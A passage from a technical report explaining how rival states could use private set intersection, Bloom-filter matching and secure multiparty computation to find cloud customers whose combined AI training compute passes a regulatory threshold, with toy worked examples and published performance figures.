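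Several variants make the attacks harder. One puts all of a customer's fields into a single filter, which hides how often any one name occurs. Another, XOR-folding, splits the row in half and compares the halves bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Folding SEVERNY's row gives 1111111100, and an attacker who sees the final 0 cannot tell whether both original bits were 1 or both were 0.

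| Similarity to SEVERNY | Two-letter pieces | 20-bit filter | Folded to 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVERNYI | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| MERIDIAN | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In this tiny example, folding also brings the wrong name much closer to the right one. The effect is smaller with longer filters, but the trade-off remains. A third kind of hardening flips some bits at random to disguise the frequencies, though *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* describes it as largely unvalidated in practice.

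Combining the fields and folding the row provide no formal guarantee of privacy. Random flipping can provide one, called differential privacy, but a stronger guarantee makes true matches harder to recognise. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025) nevertheless finds that most applications use Bloom filters or similar encodings, because they can handle large databases and match about as well as software working on the readable data. Linkage based on MPC has provable privacy but usually needs far more computing and communication. A weak or missing guarantee seems a good reason for rival states not to exchange Bloom filters directly, although A and B could still use them as inputs to an MPC protocol that keeps the rows hidden.

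### Ma3tch and FIU.net

European governments have for years used a related method called Ma3tch (for "autonomous anonymous analysis"), which the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security developed. FCInet uses it, as does FIU.net, the network that connects the EU's financial intelligence units.

Ma3tch sends one filter for a whole list of people. According to Geelhoed and Hoving, the sender selects and standardises records, and the software reduces each one to a set of characteristics. It then combines the characteristics of all the records into the filter, a single row of bits. In their simplified example, three suspects with seven characteristics each fill 17 of 30 positions. The receiver calculates the characteristics of its own suspects in the same way, and a suspect matches if all of their characteristics are in the filter. The sender learns of the match only if the receiver then asks it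 for more information.

Because the characteristics are pooled, an unrelated person can match by coincidence, and the sender decides how often this should happen. Geelhoed and Hoving give a range from one in 1,000 to one in seven. If B sent such a filter to A and both had recorded their shared customers identically, A would get 120 true matches, plus about 50 false ones at a rate of one in 1,000 or about 7,100 at one in seven. At the higher rate, fewer than two per cent of its matches would be real.

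The imprecision protects B against a dictionary attack. A has the filter and the algorithms, so it can test 100 million company names as well as its own customers. If those names included all of B's customers, the one-in-1,000 filter would leave A with about 130,000 candidates, 30,000 of them genuine. The one-in-seven filter would leave over 14 million. Sending several filters made from the same records could weaken this protection. If their errors were independent, only one wrong name in 16,807 would pass all five of a set of one-in-seven filters.

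Because of this protection, A has to ask B which matches are real, and each question reveals one of A's customers. With the one-in-seven filter, A would have to name over 7,000 customers that B does not have to confirm the 120 they share. The method was designed for investigators following up a few suspects through formal requests for legal assistance, so it suits a short watchlist better than a whole register.

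A match also reveals how the sender chose its records. If B makes a filter only from customers above 10²⁵ FLOP, A learns that any matching customer has probably passed that amount in B. Lawyers have disagreed about whether data protection rules apply to such filters. Balboni and Macenaite argued in 2013 that they do not, because Ma3tch compares anonymous profiles. Geelhoed and Hoving reject this because the receiver has the algorithms and gains information about a specific person with each match. They conclude that a filter that produces a match contains pseudonymised personal data. In cloud registers, this would apply to individual customers and owners, but not to company names as such.

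The published results cover how much Ma3tch is used, not how accurately it matches records. The European Commission's *assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019) reports that FIU.net gained Ma3tch in April 2014 and that 18 financial intelligence units were using it in December 2017, up from 15 that February. The number of filters rose from 90 at the end of 2016 to 126 in April 2018. The Commission still concluded that the units were not using the tool to its full potential, even though EU law obliges them to cooperate on such matching. A new version of FIU.net with cross-matching went live on 3 February 2025, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025), so the older figures may not describe the present system. They do suggest that states may make little use of a matching tool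 even when it works and the law requires them to use it.

### Approximate matching inside the protocol

Fuzzy PSI moves the tolerance for small differences into the cryptographic protocol. Each party represents every record as a point, a list of numbers, and the protocol finds pairs of points within a chosen distance of each other. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) describes two stages. A coarse mapping first picks out pairs that might be close, and a second test then checks the distance between the points in each of those pairs. Without the first stage, the protocol would have to test all 1.5 billion pairs of A's and B's records.

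The computing time and data transfer needed for private fuzzy matching have fallen quickly. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) reports tests with 65,536 points on each side, slightly more than A's whole register. Each point had eight numbers, and two points matched if none of their corresponding numbers differed by more than 32. The new protocol ran 50 times faster than one earlier protocol and 145 times faster than another. When the permitted difference was 16, it sent one-thirteenth and one-seventh as much data as those two protocols, respectively.

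These speeds do not directly apply to company names, which are not lists of eight numbers. A Bloom filter can serve as a point because similar names produce similar filters. The rows for SEVERNY and SEVERNYI differ in one bit, while those for SEVERNY and MERIDIAN differ in 15. However, a real filter would need around a thousand numbers rather than eight. For a first trial between states, several match keys and an exact PSI protocol look like the safer choice, because the authorities can inspect the keys in advance and officials can understand why two records matched.

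### How many matches will be wrong

With any method, even a tiny error rate matters because the registers are so large. A's 50,000 records and B's 30,000 form 1.5 billion pairs, of which only 120 are true matches. A rule that finds 90 per cent of the true matches would find 108.

| False-match rate per pair (invented example) | True matches found | False matches | Share of reported matches that are right |
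|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 108 | 15 | 88% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 108 | 150 | 42% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 108 | 1,500 | 7% |

Even if a rule wrongly matched only one pair in a million, 14 out of 15 of its matches would be false. A Ma3tch filter set to one false match per 1,000 customers tested has a false-match rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per pair here, because each test covers all 30,000 of B's records at once.

The authorities can estimate the rate of false matches from the match keys. If a key has n equally common values, about one in n pairs of unrelated records will agree on it by chance. The date of incorporation, which could be any of about 20,000 days in the past 55 years, would produce 75,000 false matches on its own. Adding another field with 5,000 equally common values would reduce this to 15. Real values are not equally common, so the true figure will be higher. Each additional key that the rule accepts also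 adds false matches.

A better estimate requires a trial on records whose true matches are known. An error rate of 10⁻⁸ produces only about ten errors in a billion pairs, so the trial would need two lists of at least 32,000 companies each. The authorities could take these from public company registers. Such lists would not include the misspellings and gaps in real customer records, so the authorities would have to measure separately how many true matches the rule misses. They also need to agree beforehand on how to check a match, because a false match may put an innocent company under suspicion.

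The most effective way to reduce false matches may be to compare fewer records. Suppose only 100 of A's customers and 60 of B's have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching just these gives 6,000 pairs, and even a loose rule with a false-match rate of 10⁻⁴ would produce an average of 0.6 false matches. The authorities could then match records with different spellings or a shared owner, which would produce too many false matches across the full registers. The invented developer would be included, as it used at least 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each country. But if it had split its computing in A equally among five subsidiaries, each would have used only 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and A would have left them all out. Each authority should therefore group its own records by owner before it decides which customers are large enough to match.

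## Finding shared customers with private set intersection

Once A and B have normalised their records and agreed on match keys, a computer can check their two lists for exact matches. Private set intersection (PSI) does this with the entries in disguised form. Engineers most often use a method that goes back to 1986 and takes only seconds for registers of this size, but it does not limit what the list of shared customers itself reveals.

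### Masking every name twice

The method relies on a mask that two parties can apply in either order. Raising a number to a secret power has this property, because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ. A name masked by both A and B therefore looks the same whichever party masks it first.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *PSI based on ECDH*, set out the modern version in a draft standard, which expired in April 2025 without adoption. It is named after Diffie-Hellman, the key-exchange technique it borrows from, and runs as follows:

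1. A and B convert each entry into an element of an agreed mathematical group, using the same public hash function. A chooses a secret exponent a and B chooses b. Each raises its own entries to its own exponent.
2. They exchange the masked lists.
3. Each raises the entries it has received to its own exponent.
4. Each returns the doubly masked entries to their owner, with index numbers that show which is which.
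5. Each looks for values that occur in both doubly masked lists, and uses the index numbers to find the customers they belong to.

If only A should learn the result, only B returns a list in step 4. If A should learn only the count, B also removes the index numbers and shuffles the list, so A can see how many entries match but not which.

A small example can use arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the hash function turns the names of A's three customers into 2, 3 and 4, and the names of B's three customers into 3, 6 and 13. A's secret exponent is 3 and B's is 5.

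| Invented toy run, modulo 23 | A's customers | B's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Names as numbers | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 6, 13 |
| After the owner's mask | 8, 4, 18 | 13, 2, 4 |
| After both masks | 16, 12, 3 | 12, 8, 18 |

Only 12 appears in both lists on the last line. A finds it in second place and B in first place, so both know that they share customer 3. A's copy of 3 was first raised to 3³ = 27, which leaves 4, and then to 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. B's copy was first raised to 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, and then to 13³ = 2,197, which also leaves 12. The number 4 appears in both lists after the first mask, but this is a coincidence, because A and B had used different exponents.

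### Why a real group must be much larger

B can easily break the toy version. It knows that its customer 3 and A's masked entry 4 both ended up as 12, so A's exponent must turn 3 into 4. B tries 1, 2 and then 3, which works. With A's secret exponent, B can mount the same dictionary attack as on plain hashes.

The toy group also has only 11 usable numbers, so if A entered all 50,000 of its customers, about 4,500 would be assigned to each number and almost everything would match.

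Real systems use groups of around 2²⁵⁶ points on an elliptic curve. The best known general method for finding the exponent on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, this would take about ten trillion years.

The security of the protocol rests on a slightly stronger assumption than the difficulty of finding the exponent. *DP-PSI* (2022) gives the standard definition of this decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption. If g generates the group and a, c and r are random exponents, nobody can feasibly distinguish

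(g, gᵃ, gᶜ, gᵃᶜ) from (g, gᵃ, gᶜ, gʳ).

To apply this to the registers, let g be a customer that A and B share, and gᶜ another company B is curious about. B has seen gᵃ, the shared customer under A's mask. The other company under A's mask would be gᵃᶜ. By the assumption, B cannot tell gᵃᶜ from a random element, so it cannot tell whether the company is in A's list.

The hash function in step 1 matters for the same reason. In the toy run, 4 is the square of 2, and A's masked entries, 8 and 18, keep that relationship because 8² = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. B could notice this and learn something about A's names without knowing the exponent. A proper hash function scatters names over the group so that nobody can find such relationships. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a working system of this type, uses a fresh hash function for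 every run. With fresh exponents as well, neither side can compare masked lists from different quarters.

A large quantum computer could calculate the exponents. This is already a concern for states, because B could store A's masked list today and test names against it once such a machine exists. It is hard to judge whether a list of cloud customers from 2026 would still be worth having by then. *Post-Quantum Private Set Intersection with Ultra-Efficient Online Performance* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement protocol designed to withstand quantum attacks. The protocol sends little data during the match but, for very large lists, a great deal beforehand.

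### Hiding a list in a polynomial

A second approach uses homomorphic encryption (HE) and suits an authority with a short watchlist. Li and colleagues explain it with a financial intelligence unit that checks its suspects against a bank's customers. The unit turns its list s₁, …, sₙ into a polynomial

f(x) = (x − s₁)(x − s₂) … (x − sₙ),

which is zero for every name on the list and for no other. It multiplies this out, encrypts the coefficients and sends them to the bank with the public key. For each of its own customers d, the bank chooses a new random number r, calculates an encryption of

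r·f(d) + d

and sends it back. The bank only has to multiply the encrypted coefficients by numbers it knows and add up the results.

Suppose A's watchlist consists of 3 and 4, again modulo 23, so f(x) = x² − 7x + 12. B's customers are 3, 6 and 13. For customer 3, f is zero, so B's reply decrypts to 3 whatever r is. For customer 6, f is 6, and if B picks r = 7, the reply decrypts to 7 × 6 + 6 = 48, which is 2 modulo 23. For customer 13, f is 21, and r = 2 gives 2 × 21 + 13 = 55, which is 9 modulo 23. A therefore receives 3, 2 and 9, and recognises only 3, which is on its watchlist.

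The other two look random because f(d) is not zero. As r runs from 1 to 22, the product 6r takes each value from 1 to 22 exactly once, so if B picks r at random, every product is equally likely. Adding 6 only shifts the values. Since A does not know r, it can learn almost nothing from the number 2 about which customer B started with. In such a small range, though, a non-match would coincide with a name on the watchlist one time in 11. A real system uses numbers so large that this practically never happens.

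For each of its own customers, B has to evaluate a polynomial with as many terms as A's list has names. Checking a watchlist of 30 names against B's 30,000 records requires about 900,000 operations on encrypted numbers, which takes 90 seconds if each operation takes 100 microseconds. Checking A's full register would require 1.5 billion operations and take 42 hours. Engineers can shorten this by sorting the names into small groups first, but for two full registers the Diffie-Hellman method is simpler and faster.

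### Faster protocols

Exponentiation is slow and homomorphic encryption is slower, so most research since 2014 has tried to replace them with hashing and other fast operations.

One family of private set intersection protocols uses oblivious transfer, in which one party holds two messages and the other receives only the one it chooses, without the first learning which. About 128 transfers require slow public-key arithmetic, and the parties can extend these into millions more by hashing. The transfers set up an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets A calculate a code for any name while B gets codes only for its own names. A then sends B the codes for all its customers, and B looks for its own codes among them.

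In the best-known protocol of this family, B first sorts its names into a table. Each name may go in any of three places, and A does not know which one B used, so A has to send three codes per customer. Newer protocols avoid this repetition with a compact encoding called an oblivious key-value store. B turns its list into a table between 3 and 30 per cent longer than the list. Looking up a name from the list gives a value that B chose, and looking up any other name gives a random-looking value. Nobody can tell from the table which names B put in.

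Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Than Ever*, explain how the leading protocols combine such a table with vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a way of supplying two parties with long lists of related random numbers. Stripped down, A ends up calculating for each of its customers x

code(x) = C(x) + Δ × (P(x) − H(x)).

H(x) is a public hash of the name x, and P(x) is the value that B's table gives for x. C(x) is a random value that B can calculate, and Δ is a number that only A has. The VOLE numbers let A work out the result without seeing C(x) or P(x).

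B builds the table so that P(x) equals H(x) for its own customers. For a shared customer the bracket is therefore zero, and A's code is C(x), which B recognises. Suppose C(x) is 9 and Δ is 5, modulo 23. A match gives 9. If the name is not in B's list and the bracket is 4, the code is 9 + 5 × 4 = 29, which reduces to 6, and B cannot undo this without Δ. As in the polynomial protocol, a term is zero for a match and scrambles the result for any other name, but the parties no longer need to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

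Faster protocols have raised some doubts about security. Han, Kim and colleagues, in *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, found a flaw in the security proof of an existing protocol and practical attacks by a malicious party. A dishonest B could fit more names into its table than it had declared and so test more of A's customers than the two had agreed. Where states ration queries, B could exceed its limit this way. Han and colleagues proposed that A contribute a random value to the hashing so that B cannot prepare the table in advance. Bellare, Ranjan and Riepel (2026), in *Just-in-Time-OPRFs and a Modular Framework for Fast Private Set Intersection*, have since put protocols based on oblivious transfer and VOLE into one framework, with explicit figures for the security that each choice of parameters provides. An authority buying such a system could reasonably ask its supplier for those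 figures.

### Measured speeds

The newest improvement is a faster way to build the compact table. *Multi-PGBF* (Wu, Yuen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from August, reports building it in 65 to 78 per cent less time than a widely used earlier method, which makes the complete protocols faster in most settings.

Ling and colleagues published the most useful recent figures for complete runs. They tested several protocols on one laptop with an Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. The table leaves out their own new protocol.

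| Protocol type | Security | Entries per side | Local network | 100 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie-Hellman type, count only | Semi-honest | 65,536 | 5.4 s | 5.7 s | 8.9 s | 4.5 MB |
| | | 16.8 million | 1,159 s | 1,247 s | 2,077 s | 1,140 MB |
| Oblivious transfer | Semi-honest | 65,536 | 0.14 s | 0.7 s | 5.5 s | 6.9 MB |
| | | 16.8 million | 48 s | 197 s | 1,512 s | 1,893 MB |
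| VOLE | Semi-honest | 65,536 | 0.04 s | 0.2 s | 1.8 s | 2.3 MB |
| | | 16.8 million | 22 s | 67 s | 465 s | 491 MB |
| VOLE | Malicious | 65,536 | 0.05 s | 0.3 s | 2.8 s | 3.3 MB |
| | | 16.8 million | 23 s | 76 s | 501 s | 572 MB |

In *Faster Than Ever*, Ling and colleagues claim that their protocol is faster still, taking 14.4 seconds for the larger lists on a local network in the semi-honest model and 14.6 seconds in the malicious one. The paper appeared at a security conference in February 2026, but a preprint of it bears a withdrawal notice dated 9 January, two days after submission, with no reason given. Authors sometimes withdraw preprints for harmless reasons, but a state doesn't need to save a few seconds and can wait for other cryptographers to examine the new protocol before using it.

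The last two protocols differ in their protection against malicious parties, which matters to rival states. This protection adds about five per cent to the time on a local network and 16 per cent to the traffic for the larger lists. An authority that wants a list of shared customers therefore has little reason to choose semi-honest security for speed. Neither protocol stops an authority from entering invented customers.

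### Time and traffic for A and B

In the invented example, A masks its own 50,000 entries and then B's 30,000, while B masks its own 30,000 and then A's 50,000. That makes 160,000 exponentiations. One processor core needs roughly 50 to 100 microseconds for each, so the job takes 8 to 16 seconds on one core, or half that if A and B work at the same time.

A masked entry on a common curve takes up 32 bytes. If only A learns the result, A sends 50,000 entries and B sends 30,000 and returns A's 50,000, for a total of about 4.2 MB without index numbers. Returning B's entries as well brings the total to 5.1 MB. The draft by Wang and colleagues lets the parties shorten the returned entries to 16 bytes, which reduces the total to 3.8 MB. Shortening could make two different customers look alike, but the chance is under one in 280 trillion as long as the lists have fewer than 2⁴⁰ entries in total,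 so spelling mistakes are a far more serious source of error.

Two published measurements support the timing:

- The Diffie-Hellman-type protocol in the table took 5.4 seconds for 65,536 entries per side. At four exponentiations per entry that is 21 microseconds each, or 41 if each side kept its own core busy throughout.
- Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, in *On Deploying Secure Computing*, report 47.4 seconds for 100,000 entries per side. That is at most 119 microseconds per exponentiation, and it includes the time for encrypting an amount attached to each entry.

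The estimate lies between the two and, if anything, seems slightly pessimistic for current hardware. Using three match keys per customer would triple the time and data, to between 24 and 48 seconds and 12.5 MB. Comparing only A's 100 largest customers with B's 60 largest would take about 320 exponentiations, which a single core can do in a fraction of a second.

At ten million records on each side, the Diffie-Hellman method needs 40 million exponentiations. These would take one core 33 to 67 minutes, but each entry is independent, so 32 cores would finish in about two minutes or less. Traffic would rise to 960 MB if only one side learns the result, which takes 77 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s and 13 minutes at 10 Mbit/s. Scaling down the figures in the table suggests that a VOLE protocol with malicious security would send about 340 MB and take around 14 seconds on a local network or 45 seconds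 at 100 Mbit/s. At this size, the faster protocols start to justify their added complexity. A register of every cloud account might be this large, though one limited to large customers rarely would be.

Speed hardly matters for a first match between A and B, so they can choose a protocol on other grounds. The Diffie-Hellman protocol is short enough for engineers on both sides to read every line of the code, but it assumes that both sides behave honestly. In step 4, B could return random numbers in place of A's doubly masked entries. A would find no matches and have no way of detecting the deception, while B would learn all 120 matches. B could also disconnect as soon as it had received its own list back. The draft lets the parties take turns sending their entries in batches, mainly to cope with large lists. With batches of 1,000, this would also limit how far ahead B could get before disconnecting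 to about 1,000 entries.

With a VOLE protocol that has malicious security, B can't pass off random numbers as a correct run and still get the result itself, because only one side receives a result. For both authorities to get the result, they would have to run the protocol twice, swapping roles the second time, and make sure that each enters the same list both times. A third option, for short lists, is a Diffie-Hellman protocol published in 2021 with proven security against malicious parties. At the time, it was the fastest protocol of any kind for lists of 500 entries or fewer. A comparison of only the largest customers would fit within that limit.

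### Watchlists, amounts and a third country

Matching a watchlist of 30 names against B's register of 30,000 customers takes around 60,000 exponentiations with the basic method, nearly all of them to mask B's customers. The match takes 3 to 6 seconds and exchanges about 1 MB of data, so A and B don't need a special protocol for it.

Specialized protocols become worthwhile when one list is much longer than the other. Ling and colleagues tested 256 names against 16.8 million over a 10 Mbit/s connection. A protocol based on homomorphic encryption (HE) finished in 9 seconds and sent 3.9 MB, while their general-purpose protocol took 206 seconds and sent 256 MB. The 9 seconds exclude a preparation step that the holder of the long list performs once. Ling and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose protocol is probably faster if the longer list is less than 64 times as long as the shorter one.

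Preparation also helps an authority that receives queries from many countries. Raykova, Schoppmann and Wang designed a protocol in which the holder of a large list publishes an encoding of it once, and any number of others can then separately match their own lists against it. The protocol is secure against malicious parties. B could publish one encoding each quarter and use it to answer both A and C.

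Regulators will usually want amounts of computing as well as names. One way to share these is for B to encrypt each customer's FLOP figure with a key derived from the customer's name under B's mask. A sends its own names under its own mask, B adds a second mask and returns them, and A removes its own, leaving each name under B's mask alone. In the toy run, A would remove its mask from 12 by raising 12 to the fourth power, which gives 13, the value of customer 3 under B's mask. A can then decrypt B's figure for customer 3 but not those for customers 6 and 13. B must send hashes of its singly masked values rather than the values themselves, as it did in step 2, because the values would give A every key.

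This gives A the exact figure for every shared customer, which B may not accept. *Circuit PSI* avoids this by splitting the result between them. For each position in a table, A and B each get a random-looking number, and they would have to combine the two to learn whether there was a match and what amounts belong to it. They can use these numbers in a further computation, such as a sum or a threshold test, without seeing the list of shared customers. In tests by Ling and colleagues on a local network, an established VOLE-based version needed 1.2 seconds and 7 MB of traffic for 65,536 entries, and 16.8 seconds and 115 MB for a million.

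Those figures apply to semi-honest parties. Ling and colleagues know of only one version with malicious security and call it impractical because it runs nearly 20 times slower than an earlier semi-honest protocol. That judgement seems too harsh for two governments that run one match a quarter. The earlier protocol needed 2.3 seconds for 65,536 entries, so the malicious version would take about 46 seconds if the ratio holds at this size. That would be too slow for an advertising company that runs thousands of matches a day.

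With three countries, the authorities first have to decide what counts as a shared customer. An ordinary multi-party PSI protocol returns only the customers that appear in every register, so it would find the invented developer, which rents in A, B and C, but not a firm that splits its training between A and B. Such protocols now run fairly quickly and send fairly little data. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025) tests groups of up to 15 parties, finds that running time grows slowly as parties are added, and reports sending 74.8 per cent less data than one earlier protocol.

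An over-threshold protocol, like the one for network attacks, would find both firms if the threshold were two registers, but it takes more computation. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) reports about 207 seconds for five parties with 65,536 entries each and a threshold of three. The time rises in proportion to the length of the lists. An older protocol in the same comparison exceeded the time limit once the threshold was above seven.

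The authorities could also run the two-party protocol for each pair of countries. That takes 352,000 exponentiations in all, or 18 to 35 seconds on one core, and they could reuse code they have already checked. A would know which customers it shares with B and which with C, so it would also know which appear in all three registers. B and C would learn the same about their own customers. If the purpose is to find customers with computing in at least two countries, pairwise matching reveals little more than an over-threshold protocol would. Three pairs are easy to manage, but twenty countries would need 190 matches.

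### PSI in daily use

Google has used PSI for years to measure whether advertisements lead to purchases. It knows who saw an advertisement, and a shop knows who bought the product and how much they paid. Ion and colleagues describe a protocol in which the two parties learn how many people are on both lists, and the shop also learns how much those people spent in total. The parties mask the identifiers twice, as A and B would. The shop also encrypts each purchase amount with a form of HE that allows addition. Google adds up the encrypted amounts for matching identifiers and sends the total back for the shop to decrypt.

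On a typical day, each pair of companies completed about 1,000 runs, with around 100,000 entries per side in each run. A's entire register is half the size of one of these lists. Ion and colleagues put the computing and data transfer cost of one run at 0.084 US cents, so a day's runs for one pair cost less than a dollar. Data transfer was scarcer than computing, so they kept the Diffie-Hellman protocol instead of adopting newer ones that need less computing but more data transfer.

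Running times depend heavily on the software. When Ling and colleagues tried Google's public code on a related task, in which both sides attach amounts, it took 222 seconds for 65,536 entries and 45 minutes for a million. An authority should test its chosen program on a full-size dataset rather than rely on published figures for the protocol.

Google's system would suit governments in one respect, because the two companies' computers do not need a live connection. Each side leaves its masked files in a shared folder, and the other checks the folder every few minutes and carries out the next step. A and B could do the same, and inspect each file before sharing it.

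Ion and colleagues had two advantages that states may lack. Both companies' lists already used the same identifiers, so the records were ready to match before the protocol began. Contracts and code audits can also deter cheating between businesses, and Ion and colleagues chose semi-honest security after weighing these safeguards and the parties' incentives. Contracts between rival governments are hard to enforce, which is a good reason to accept the small extra overhead of malicious security.

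Much larger matches are technically possible. In *Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-Element Sets*, Kamara, Mohassel and colleagues (2013) noted that the best two-party protocols of their time could handle only a few thousand entries, and used an untrusted outside server to match larger lists. Rindal, Sun and Xu, in *A Plug-n-Play Framework for Scaling Private Set*, later set out to match lists of a billion entries for the payments company Visa without changing the underlying protocols. By then, according to their paper, private matching took only about five times as much computing and traffic as comparing the lists openly.

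## Adding up a customer's computing with secure multiparty computation

PSI can show A, B and C that they share the invented developer. To learn whether the developer has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, they also have to add up their three figures for its computing, which none of them wants to show the others. MPC lets them do this by splitting each figure into random-looking pieces and calculating with the pieces.

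### Splitting a figure into shares

The simplest way to split a number is additive secret sharing, which Varkel (2026) explains in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*. The owner of the number picks all but one of the pieces, called shares, at random, then chooses the last one so that all the shares add up to the number.

In the invented example, the authorities count in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is 100. They calculate modulo 1,000, so they keep only the last three digits of any result. Each authority splits its figure for the developer into three shares and sends one to each of three computers, called nodes.

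| Invented example, modulo 1,000 | Developer's computing | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority A | 40 | 312 | 551 | 177 |
| Authority B | 35 | 620 | 204 | 211 |
| Authority C | 30 | 87 | 498 | 445 |
| Sum | 105 | 19 | 253 | 833 |

A chose 312 and 551 at random. They add up to 863, so the last share has to be 177 to make 1,040, which is 40 modulo 1,000. Each node adds the three shares it has received, also modulo 1,000. Node 1 gets 312 + 620 + 87 = 1,019, which reduces to 19. If the nodes published their results, anyone could add 19, 253 and 833 to get 1,105, which reduces to the total of 105.

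Two nodes that pool their shares of A's figure still learn nothing about it. If nodes 1 and 2 hold 312 and 551, a third share of 177 would make the figure 40, 178 would make it 41, and 37 would make it 900. The third share is equally likely to be any number, so every figure fits equally well. This protection does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so a quantum computer could not break it. The authorities still have to encrypt the shares on their way to the nodes, because someone who recorded all three could add them up and recover the figure.

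The modulus must be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 1,000, a total of 1,040 units would look the same as 40. Real systems often use 2⁶⁴, which is well above any likely total.

Nodes can also multiply a shared number by a public one without communicating, because each can multiply its own share. If the authorities agreed on a conversion rate, they could therefore submit chip-hours for each type of chip and have the nodes apply that rate to all three countries' figures.

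### Comparing the total with the threshold

Publishing the total of 105 would let each authority subtract its own figure and learn the rest, so the nodes should keep the total in shares and reveal only whether it is at least 100.

Node 1 first subtracts 100 from its share, which turns 19 into 919. The three shares now add up to 2,005, or 5 modulo 1,000. If the developer had used only 95 units, the result would have been 995, which stands for −5. As long as no total can reach 600, a hundreds digit of 0 to 4 in the result means that the developer has reached the threshold, and 5 to 9 means that it has not.

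No node can work out this digit from its own share. Adding only the hundreds digits of 919, 253 and 833 gives 19, which ends in 9 and would wrongly put the developer below the threshold. The correct digit also depends on the carries from the other columns. The units add up to 9 + 3 + 3 = 15, so 1 carries to the tens. The tens then add up to 1 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 10, so 1 carries to the hundreds, bringing their total to 20, which ends in 0.

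The nodes therefore have to add column by column while keeping the digits and carries in shares. Computers do this with binary digits. The nodes can find the carry from two binary digits by multiplying them, because the carry and the product are each 1 only when both digits are 1. At the end, the nodes reveal only the leading digit, so the authorities learn that the developer has used at least 100 units, but not that it has used 105.

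Comparing costs more than adding because the nodes cannot multiply two shared numbers on their own. If x and y each consist of three shares, their product contains terms such as node 1's share of x times node 2's share of y, and neither node has both. A common solution dates from 1991. Before the computation starts, the nodes obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. They then reveal x − a and y − b, which give nothing away because a and b are random, and use

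xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

With x = 7, y = 5, a = 3 and b = 9, the right-hand side is 27 + 36 − 12 − 16 = 35. Every term is either public or a public number times a shared one, so each node can calculate its share of the answer alone. But the nodes must first exchange messages to reveal x − a and y − b.

Such an exchange is called a round. In a 64-digit binary number, a carry may have to pass through all 64 columns, but nodes can shorten this to six or seven rounds by combining columns in pairs, then in fours, and so on. Varkel notes that rounds and network delay, rather than the arithmetic, often determine the speed of MPC. Division is even slower than multiplication, so a sensible design avoids it.

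### Adding without knowing who the customer is

So far, everyone has known which three figures belong to the developer. But usually the authorities need to find the matching records and add up the figures in them in one computation, without learning which customers they share.

Google's advertising system combines the two tasks by computing a count and a sum for the people on both lists. Athur Raghuvir, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol*, call this private intersection sum and refer to its version for large datasets as Private Join and Compute. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (2025) defines the equivalent for three or more parties, where every party learns the count and one party, the leader, learns the sum. *PEPSI* (2023) uses homomorphic encryption to calculate such sums when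 one list is much longer than the other.

To find a developer over the threshold, however, the authorities need a separate total for each customer instead of one sum for all of them. Circuit PSI makes this possible because it leaves the result of the matching in shares. In the version that *Secure Machine Learning over Relational Data* (2021) uses, A and B receive two shared numbers for each of A's 50,000 customers:

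- an indicator, which is 1 if B has the same customer and 0 if not;
- an amount, which is B's figure for a shared customer and a random number for any other.

They multiply the two and add A's own figure. The developer's total is 40 + 1 × 35 = 75. If another of A's customers has 60 units but is not in B's register, and the random number is 612, that customer's total is 60 + 0 × 612 = 60. The computation then compares all 50,000 totals with 100 and reveals only the names of customers that reach 100. Neither of these two does, so A and B learn nothing else about them. The work of matching is proportional to the combined length of the lists.

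*PrivacyGo* (2025) reaches the same result, starting from a protocol for measuring advertising. One party disguises each matching encrypted amount with a random number and returns it to the other party, instead of adding the amounts up. This splits each amount between the two parties without revealing to the owner of the amounts which ones matched. The protocol also accepts amounts from both parties, which A and B would need.

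### Three registers in one table

To find the developer, A and B need C's figure as well. Li and colleagues propose a suitable order of work for tracing financial crime: match the records, analyse the whole table in encrypted form, and decrypt only the few entities of interest. With cloud registers, the procedure could look like this:

1. Each authority splits the match key and the amount in every record into shares, and sends these to the nodes. Together they form a table with 88,000 rows.
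2. The nodes sort the table by match key without revealing any of the keys.
3. They compare each row with its neighbours and add the amounts where the keys are the same.
4. They compare each total with 100, and reveal the match key if the total is large enough.

Here the developer's three rows end up next to each other and add up to 105, so the authorities learn its name. A firm with 60 units in A and 25 in B would total 85 and remain hidden. The procedure would also find a firm that passed the threshold with computing from only two countries.

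Sorting reduces the number of comparisons a circuit needs. *Secure and Scalable Circuit-based Protocol for Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2023) describes two circuits for two lists of n entries. The simplest compares every pair, which takes about n² comparisons, while one based on sorting takes about n log n. For the three registers, sorting would cut the number of comparisons from 2.1 billion to a small multiple of 1.4 million.

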